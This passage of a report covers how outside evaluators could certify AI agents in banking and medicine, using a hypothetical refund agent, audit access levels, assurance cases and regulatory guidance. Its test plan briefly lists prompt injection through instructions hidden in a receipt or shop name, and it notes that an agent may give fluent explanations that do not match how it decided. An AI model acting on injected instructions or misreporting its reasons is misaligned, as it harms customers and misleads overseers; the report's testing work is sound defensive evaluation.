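Real failures also cluster, for example when one shop sends faulty data for a week. When Pan and colleagues analysed self-driving car tests, Waymo's cars seemed to leave autonomous mode less often per mile over time. After the researchers allowed for extra variation between months, they could no longer distinguish this trend from chance. The bank should therefore group its refunds by shop and by week before it calculates a bound.

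## What documents, records and access does an evaluator need?

To interpret a failure rate, an evaluator has to know which version of the agent produced it, what the agent had permission to do and how the tester chose the cases. The vendor and the bank hold most of this information, so the evaluator needs documents from both and enough access to check that the documents describe the agent customers use.

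### The evaluator's file

The EU AI Act lists the technical documentation required for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the list. The refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, so its vendor wouldn't have to follow the list, but a certifier could still start from it. The table compares the list with what an evaluator of the refund agent would need.

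| What the evaluator needs | Why | Where Annex IV covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and operating conditions | The test cases have to match the customers and requests the agent will face | Points 1 and 3 |
| Exact versions of the model and scaffold | Results for one version may not hold for another | Points 1 and 2 |
| Tools and permissions | They determine how much damage a mistake can do | Point 1 covers links to other software, but not permissions |
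| Hazard analysis | It shows which failures the tests should look for | Points 3 and 5 |
| Test plans and all results, including failures | A vendor could otherwise present only its best runs | Points 2 and 4 |
| Human-oversight design | Employees catch errors only if they have the time and information to do so | Points 2 and 3 |
| Operating logs | They show whether the live agent behaves as it did in the test | Point 2 covers test logs only |
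| Incident history | Past failures show what earlier tests missed | Not listed, though point 9 requires a plan for future monitoring |
| Suppliers | A supplier can change the model or a tool without telling the bank | Point 2 covers the use of third-party systems and tools |

The file needs the full text of the agent's instructions and all its settings as well as the model's version number, because a change to the instructions, tools or filters can make earlier test results out of date even if the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift. The evaluator should compare the recorded instructions and settings with the live agent instead of relying on the vendor's copy.

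A hazard analysis lists the ways the agent could cause harm, how serious each would be and what should prevent it. For example, the refund agent might misread the currency on a shop's document and pay back €180 instead of 180 Danish kroner (about €24). The safeguard might be to compare the refund with the original card transaction. The evaluator can then check whether anybody has tested that safeguard.

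The vendor should write and date its test plan before the first run, so that the evaluator can compare the planned tests with the reported ones. Annex IV requires all test reports, dated and signed. But if a vendor stops a test that is going badly and never writes a report, only the plan would show that a test is missing.

Annex IV fits systems that sort or score people better than it fits systems that act. It covers labelling procedures, "the main classification choices" and, where relevant, training data, which a vendor that rents its model usually can't describe. It doesn't explicitly mention several things that matter for an agent:

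- the permissions of each tool, including which data it can change, its spending limit and which program enforces that limit
- the agent's instructions, and what it remembers between conversations
- the trajectory of every test run, and how many times each task ran
- how the bank can reverse an action, such as a payment to the wrong person
- how much notice the model's supplier must give before it changes or withdraws the model

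The annex sets a minimum, and its headings are broad enough that a provider could write something under each one and still leave all of this out, though a careful provider could include it. Other articles of the Act cover operating logs and the reporting of serious incidents. An evaluator also wants records of minor incidents, because ten small wrong refunds may have the same cause as a future large one.

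According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must prepare the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Small companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form should save a start-up some work, but a certifier would still need the complete list of permissions. The Commission can amend Annex IV in response to technical progress, so it could add the missing items without new legislation.

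### Turning documents into an argument

More documents don't necessarily help an evaluator. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people. They also need to know what each document is supposed to prove.

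An assurance case makes this explicit. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Suppose the refund agent's vendor claims that no customer can use the agent to obtain more than €200 that the bank doesn't owe them. A fragment of the case might look like this:

- Claim: no customer can obtain more than €200 that the bank doesn't owe them.
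  - Sub-claim 1: no payment exceeds €200. Evidence: the payment service, a separate program that the agent can't change, rejected every larger payment in a test, and an outside engineer reviewed its code.
  - Sub-claim 2: the agent can't refund the same purchase twice. Evidence: the payment service rejected all repeat refunds, including pairs of requests sent at the same moment.
  - Sub-claim 3: the live payment service has the settings that the evaluator tested. Evidence: the evaluator exported the live settings and compared them.
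- Rebuttal: a customer with twelve purchases of €150 could talk the agent into refunding all twelve, and gain €1,800.

All three sub-claims can be true while the claim is false. The vendor could narrow the claim to €200 per purchase, which is accurate but less reassuring. Or it could make the payment service stop at €200 per customer per month and send anything above that to an employee. The second option needs its own sub-claim and test, plus evidence that employees catch wrong refunds. Someone with accounts in three names might still take €600, which would be a further rebuttal.

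The rebuttal is the most useful part of the exercise because it can expose a problem that nobody would otherwise notice, even with every document in the file in order. It is also the part a vendor has least reason to write, so the evaluator should look for rebuttals independently, and the final case should keep those the vendor couldn't answer.

The payment service enforces the limits, so this fragment doesn't depend on how the AI model behaves. It would be much harder to get evidence that the agent pays customers the refunds they are owed, because that would depend on the model.

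### What developers disclose

Public information is limited, at least for general-purpose agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each, using public sources and correspondence with developers. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%).

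Platforms for building business agents, the type of product a bank would be most likely to buy, lacked information in 66% of these entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items.

Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three. Security and management certificates were more common. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, its platform for building business agents, but publishes neither the methods nor the results.

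Missing public information doesn't prove that nobody did the tests, since a vendor may show a bank its results under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers also left out specialised agents, so their figures better describe the platforms a vendor might use to build a refund agent than the refund agents themselves.

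### When the deployer can't open the model

Almost all the agents in the Index relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers who used their own models. Most agent vendors therefore depend on another company's model to make their agents' decisions. They can send it text and read its replies, but they can't inspect how it works or find out exactly how it was trained.

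Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform's provider and the business that deploys it. The provider can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the model. If the refund agent starts rejecting valid claims from one shop, the bank can see the rejections, the vendor can see the instructions, and only the model's developer can investigate the model. An evaluator hired by the bank may have no contract with that developer.

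The evaluator can still test the whole agent from outside, but each result applies only to the model tested. The vendor's contract should therefore fix the exact model version and require notice of any change. The evaluator can also check for undisclosed changes by regularly sending the live agent the same test questions and comparing the pattern of answers. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check, using a statistical signature, to confirm that the model in use is the one an auditor examined.

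A bad update to a shared model family could also affect a bank's refund agent, its fraud checker and its competitors' agents on the same day. The file should name the model behind every component, including any AI system that checks the agent's work, since products with different brands may use the same model.

One advantage of having so few model families is that evaluators can study each one closely and reuse what they learn. A thorough assessment of one model could support the assurance cases of hundreds of agents, if it covers the version they use. Evaluators would still need to test the agents themselves. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who see only a model's documentation may get false assurance.

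### Four levels of access

An evaluator can conclude more when it can examine more without taking the company's word. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and study its outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access lies between the two.

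| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements and interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, all safeguards removable | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
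| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and checks of the hardware | Unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and can miss differences between what the company documents and what it does. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks most or all of its safety case, but can still miss problems in areas it didn't sample. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 should expose even well-funded deception, and Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

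In January 2026, they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon. Their cost figures are also loose estimates. Their many co-authors include staff of METR, AIUC and other assessment organisations, which would benefit from more auditing.

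Access has since improved at one company, Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". At least some of the access needed for AAL-2 is therefore practical when a developer is willing. But a small certifier like the refund agent's evaluator is unlikely to get the same terms from a model developer.

The levels are also hard to apply to an agent built on a rented model. The refund agent's evaluator might have complete access to the scaffold, partial access to the bank's records and only black-box access to the model. A single label would hide these differences, so the certificate should state the access to each part. The evaluator could reasonably claim high confidence in the €200 limit, having read its code, and much less in the agent's judgement of disputed refunds.

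### Confidentiality and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. An auditor who holds model weights or security plans becomes a target for thieves, and an auditor who works for several competitors may carry information between them. Privacy law restricts sharing some data, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. For the refund agent, the most sensitive material is probably customers' transactions and the bank's fraud rules, which a fraudster could use to avoid detection.

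*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and not enough time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards that other industries already use. In mergers, a "clean team" studies confidential data in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditor can also work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop, under a confidentiality agreement with penalties for leaks. Several people can split the audit so that none of them sees everything. For example, the refund agent's evaluator could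 read logs at the bank after the bank has removed customers' names.

Evaluators also need to keep their test cases private, because a vendor that learns them can tune the agent to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that both sides need protection. Privacy is harder to maintain when the agent runs on another company's model, because every test message passes through the vendor's scaffold and on to the model's developer. The evaluator can forbid both companies to keep the messages, but it should also retire its test cases after use.

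Secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor, let an evaluator run tests on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

These safeguards help an evaluator see the evidence, but the public may still not see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence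 it could and couldn't discuss.

Critics doubt that a company should have the power to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that it won't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that political and commercial considerations will decide what companies redact. METR's table doesn't remove that risk, but it lets readers see where they have to rely on METR's judgement. A certificate for the refund agent could include a similar list with little extra work.

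If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The refund agent's evaluator could leave out any claim it couldn't check. For instance, if the vendor won't show which model it uses, the evaluator has no basis for certifying a particular version.

### A prototype for the assessment

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have built and tried out a procedure for turning such material into a report. The assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities that the system affects. Interviews then cover the system's whole life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documentation.

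Next, the assessor scores the system with a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". Each topic gets one score for the process and another for the outcome. For example, if the topic is whether a system suits an organisation's existing work, the process score depends on how well the team studied that work, and the outcome score depends on whether the system fits it. The description of the next level up also serves as a recommendation, which the assessor can follow up at the next visit.

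The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

Giving inadequate access its own grade is sensible, because the report then records a company's refusal instead of leaving the entry blank. The single overall grade is less suitable for an agent, because the matrix weights all topics equally. For a refund agent, control over payments matters far more than most other topics.

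Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large company, which had already abandoned it. Four employees said the project began because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one interviewee called the result "something that no one was asking for".

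The other tool helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there. One user wanted to know how the tool affected the people who needed housing, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some knowledge was lost when people left. Both cases suggest that an assessor who arrives late will struggle to reconstruct early decisions, which is a strong reason to write the file as the work happens.

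The six experts who reviewed the procedure generally found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but one considered it too high-level and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The trials were also small, and only the housing tool was a new case, because Kim and colleagues had used interviews from the labelling tool to design the matrix.

The biggest gap is that the trials collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. They therefore tested the interviews but not the examination of outcomes, and would arguably get the grade for inadequate access on their own scale. Three experts also wanted changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as a separate role for the "integrators" who connect it to other software. The refund agent's vendor would be an integrator, and its interview would have to cover tools and permissions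 in detail.

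## What would certifying an agent for finance require?

Banks were checking their models long before they could buy AI agents. Supervisors expect a bank to list its models, have independent people test them, monitor them in use and take responsibility for the ones it buys. A certifier could build on these practices, but the US guidance that describes them excludes agents, so a certifier can't adopt it unchanged as a standard.

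### What supervisors expect for ordinary models

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011, was the main American guidance on model risk management for 15 years. The OCC supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A credit score fits this definition.

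Under SR 26-2, a good inventory contains enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. A bank whose refund agent and fraud checker use the same AI model needs to understand their combined risks.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. The people who challenge the model need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They assess whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and check that somebody will notice if it gets worse as customers or markets change. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

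Comparing outputs with real outcomes is easier for a credit score than for a refund agent. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but a firm may never discover that a refund was wrongly refused unless an employee rechecks the decision.

A bank that buys a model should validate it, using its own staff or an outside firm, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. It should also document and evaluate any changes it makes to fit the product to its business. For the refund agent, those would include the bank's refund policy, its tools and the €200 limit.

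### How American guidance treats agents

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based software, so the guidance covers neither the refund agent nor the program that enforces its €200 limit. In a single lending decision, SR 26-2 can cover a conventional credit score but not the agent that reads the applicant's payslips and enters her income. A validated score can therefore still be wrong because the agent misread a payslip.

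SR 26-2 is also a weak standard for the models it does cover. The agencies wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law.

Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says it leaves bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations for risk management still apply, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the text the same way. The footnote supports the second reading because it directs banks to their general risk management practices for any tool outside the guidance. But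 it leaves each bank to decide which controls are enough, and a certifier would have to settle that question.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI, introduced a framework for bank examiners.

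The OCC (2026) suggests in its supervisory framework that controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows, however simple or advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might document about each system, including what it may and may not do, who can use it, which data it can reach and when a person has to review its work. The OCC also draws attention to whether the bank can reverse an action, and to rare events that could cause serious harm.

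All of this would be useful in a certifier's checklist, but the OCC did not write a standard. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and nothing in the document is enforceable. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own material. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

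### Singapore and Britain

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover AI agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later. A firm is also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

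Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that firms should work out how best to meet the guidelines' expectations, given the nature and scale of their AI use. A certifier would therefore have to choose the pass marks. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would help.

MAS has also worked with financial firms on more technical safeguards. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a July white paper that proposes checkpoints between an agent and the systems it acts on. A checkpoint checks each proposed action against the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records the action before it happens. Firms have tried this in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

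Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has concentrated on helping firms test AI in real markets. It opened its AI Live Testing service in autumn 2025 and planned a second group of firms for April 2026. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. The FCA has chosen to rely on existing duties instead of writing special rules for AI, mainly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the rules that make named senior managers accountable. Live testing can uncover problems that tests with simulated customers would miss, but it is a form of regulatory support and doesn't give firms a certificate that other banks could rely on.

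### Four uses with different duties

"Finance" is too broad a heading for one certificate, because a refund agent and a lending agent can harm people in different ways.

| Use | Main duties | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service and payments | Pay the right person the right amount, protect accounts and handle complaints | Few wrong payments or refusals, and no payments beyond the agent's authority |
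| Credit decisions | Don't discriminate, and explain refusals | Similar applicants get similar decisions, and the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Investment advice | Recommend only what suits the client's finances, goals and tolerance for loss | The agent asks for missing facts and doesn't recommend anything until it has them |
| Anti-money-laundering work | Find and report suspicious activity without alerting the customer | The agent catches planted cases and keeps its suspicions from the customer |

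In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, Tan (2026) quotes Menon, a former head of MAS, asking why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. An evaluator can test some of these boundaries in much the same way as a refund limit. For example, a client's mandate might allow at most 60% of her savings in shares. Suitability is harder to grade because two competent advisers may recommend different funds to the same client, so the evaluator needs a range of acceptable answers and people qualified to set it.

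In anti-money-laundering work, the main difficulty is that nobody knows how many cases the bank has missed. The evaluator can plant realistic cases among ordinary alerts. If the agent catches all of 59 independent planted cases, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 5% of cases like these (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result doesn't apply to laundering methods that the evaluator didn't think of.

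### A test plan for the refund agent

The OCC framework and the Singapore proposals both start with what an agent is allowed to do. The bank could turn the refund agent's permissions and its own duties to customers into the following plan.

| Duty | Cases to include | The agent or its safeguards fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amounts | Discounts, partial returns and foreign currencies | The payment is wrong by even one cent |
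| Authority limits | Refunds of €199.99, €200.00 and €200.01; a request to split €350 into two payments | The agent exceeds the limit or doesn't refer the case |
| Identity | A stolen phone, a spouse's card and a customer's own AI agent | The agent reveals data or pays before the required checks |
| Duplicate payments | A lost confirmation; the same request in two chats at once | The customer gets the money twice |
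| Irreversible payments | A wrong payment that an employee discovers a minute later | The bank can't stop it or recover the money as planned |
| Fraud | Forged receipts and false claims, mixed with honest ones | The agent pays a false claim or refuses an honest one |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in a receipt or in a shop's name | The agent acts on the instructions |
| Complaints | An unhappy customer who never uses the word "complaint" | The agent doesn't log the complaint or pass it on |
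| Records | A random sample of completed cases | An outsider can't reconstruct the decision |

Many of the test cases should check exact amounts, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a customer buys two shirts at €35 each with a 10% discount and returns one. She paid €63, so the correct refund is €31.50, but an agent that looks only at the price list will refund €35. Test cases that involve currency conversion may also expose gaps in the policy. If the policy doesn't specify whether a customer gets back the original euro amount or the amount at today's exchange rate, the bank has to decide before anyone can grade the agent.

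Duplicate payments often begin with a technical fault. The agent requests a refund, the payment service pays it, and the confirmation gets lost. If the agent then tries again, the customer gets the money twice. A common safeguard is to attach a unique reference to each refund, so that the payment service recognises the second request as a repeat. The evaluator should cut the connection before the payment in one test and after it in another, and check that exactly one refund arrives each time. It should also check that the agent reuses the original reference when it retries.

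Identity checks have become harder because the customer may send her own AI agent. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS is developing a "Know Your Agent" protocol to establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. Banks would use it to verify agents before a transaction, as CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) explains. Until the protocol is in use, an agent with the customer's password may look exactly like the customer. The test should include an agent that has permission to ask about a purchase but not to request a refund, and the bank has to decide how its own agent could find out about that limit.

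For fraud, the report needs separate error rates for false and honest claims. The bank should state what rate of each error it accepts, and check whether honest customers from some groups are refused more often than those from other groups.

The record should contain the versions of the agent and the policy, everything the agent read, each tool call and reply, the decision, and the name of any employee who approved it. This record is needed because the agent may decide differently if it is run again, and its own explanation may leave out what influenced the decision. To test the records, the bank can give them to an employee who wasn't involved and ask her to work out the amount, the policy clause and the source of every fact in each case. If she succeeds for all 59 of 59 randomly chosen cases, the bank can be 95% confident that at least about 95% of its records are good enough.

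These duties need different pass marks. A single payment above €200 means the program enforcing the limit has a fault, so the evaluator should stop the test until the bank repairs it. The bank needs a maximum rate for each kind of mistake that depends on the agent's judgement, such as 0.1% for wrong amounts and 1% for missed complaints. Those rates determine how many runs the test needs.

### Discrimination and reasons in credit

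An agent that decides on loans needs all of this and two further tests. In the EU, credit scoring will also come under the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027.

The first test checks for unequal treatment. The evaluator writes pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that should be irrelevant, such as a name that suggests a different ethnic background. An agent can make different decisions on the same application, so a few mismatched pairs prove little. Suppose the evaluator tests 500 pairs, and the agent gives both applicants the same decision in 460. In 30 of the other 40, only the first applicant gets the loan, and in ten only the second does. If the agent were merely inconsistent, these 40 pairs should divide about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the evaluator has good evidence of unequal treatment.

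But matched pairs can miss discrimination that happens during a conversation. An agent might ask some applicants fewer questions, misunderstand their dialect or discourage them from applying. The evaluator should therefore also compare results for real applicants in different groups, including those who give up before a decision. Suppose the agent approves 60% of one group and 48% of another. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 14 points, so the gap may be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about four points. The bank has to investigate a real gap, because it can still have a lawful cause, such as different incomes, and countries differ on when unequal results alone break the law.

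The second test checks whether the reasons an agent gives for refusing credit match how it decides. American lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons, or tell them they can request those reasons, but an agent can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with its decision. If it gives low income as the only reason, the evaluator can raise the income above the bank's threshold, keep everything else the same and run the application several times. If the agent still usually refuses, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

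Many banks could make both tests easier by leaving the decision to a conventional credit model and using the agent only to collect documents and talk to the applicant. The evaluator would then have to check that the agent enters the data correctly and reports the model's reasons without changing them. This also keeps the decision within the scope of SR 26-2.

### What finance benchmarks leave untested

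Public benchmarks cover some of these skills. In Sierra's banking tasks, an agent must search about 700 documents for the right policy and then change a simulated customer's account. When the tasks came out in March 2026, the best models completed about a quarter of them on the first attempt, though newer models may do much better. These tasks resemble the refund agent's work more than most benchmark tasks do, because the agent has to find the rule as well as apply it.

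The Finance Agent Benchmark, which the testing company Vals AI released in 2025, covers analysts' work instead. It has 537 questions written with financial experts, and the agent can search the web and American companies' official filings. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at release, 46.8%, and later models have scored higher. The agent doesn't move any money in this benchmark, though a vendor could still quote a good score as evidence of financial competence. For attacks on payments, the closest public test is still the simulated bank in AgentDojo.

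None of the three shows whether an agent discriminates between loan applicants, gives them the true reasons for a refusal or leaves a record that an outsider could follow. A certifier can still use them to screen out weak models before starting the bank's own tests.

### Is the bank's own validation enough?

Many bankers would ask why they need an outside certificate. The bank's own validators know its policy and customers, see its data and can test every new version. A supervisor, unlike a private certifier, can inspect their work and punish the bank. The bank also remains responsible whatever the certificate says. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). SR 26-2 is also compatible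 with this view, since it treats the rigour of a validation as more important than where the validators sit in the organisation.

This argument is strongest for a large bank with experienced validators and an active supervisor. A small bank may have nobody who can design a prompt injection test, and it may buy the same agent as hundreds of other small banks. Each would have to repeat the same work and would have little power to make the vendor reveal anything.

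Supervision may also be weaker than the argument assumes. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to reverse the agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance. Neither proposal shows that in-house validation has failed, but a bank can't get much direction from guidance that excludes its agent.

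An outside evaluator and each bank could sensibly divide the testing according to what each can see. The evaluator could test the vendor's product once for all its customers, covering attacks, duplicate payments and record-keeping. BlackLine's AIUC-1 certificate is an early example of such product-level certification. Each bank would then test the agent with its own limits, policy and customers.

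The OCC, a US bank regulator, already lets examiners of lower-risk community banks rely more heavily on satisfactory independent tests of the banks' anti-money-laundering controls, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. Examiners could rely on a product certificate for an agent in the same way, provided they can read the full test report. They could then spend the time they save on checking how the bank has set up the agent.

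## What would certifying an agent for medicine require?

Medical regulators can keep a product off the market until its manufacturer shows it is safe and effective. Whether they can do this for an AI agent depends on what the agent is for. An agent that books appointments usually falls outside the rules for medical devices, and one that drafts a doctor's notes is a borderline case. An agent that renews prescriptions does work the law has long reserved for licensed people.

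### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including software for administrative support of health care facilities, such as appointment scheduling. A booking agent therefore isn't a device, but it could become one if it also judged how urgently a patient needs care.

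Another exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises health professionals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets its four criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated 6 January:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
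- It supports or advises a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

An agent that only records a consultation generally stays outside the device rules, but once it suggests diagnoses, it has to meet all four criteria to stay outside them. An agent that renews prescriptions by itself fails the last two, because no professional makes the decision. Decision support for patients and caregivers is also generally a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

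Under the fourth criterion, the maker must not intend professionals to rely primarily on the software's recommendation, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Professionals may do so anyway, so a certifier has to test how they behave. The guidance gives little help with agents. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

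In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has applied since May 2021. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding, so an agent that renews prescriptions could well be in class III. A device certificate wouldn't make the agent a prescriber, because the EU's 2011 directive on cross-border health care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

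| Agent | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Books appointments | Not a device | Not a device, unless it also assesses medical urgency |
| Drafts notes for a doctor to check | Usually not a device if it only documents the visit | Depends on whether the notes are meant to inform diagnosis or treatment |
| Renews prescriptions by itself | Appears to be a device | A device of at least class IIa, and possibly class III |

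British guidance is clearer about which note-taking tools count as medical devices. NHS England advised in April 2025 that a tool that only transcribes speech probably isn't one, but a tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. Since 2024, the British regulator, the MHRA, has worked with manufacturers through a programme called the AI Airlock to find out what evidence new kinds of AI device need. The second group of products, announced in 2025, included AI note-taking, but taking part doesn't give a product market approval. In October 2026, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

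### What the FDA proposes for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions for the public, some of them about agents. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

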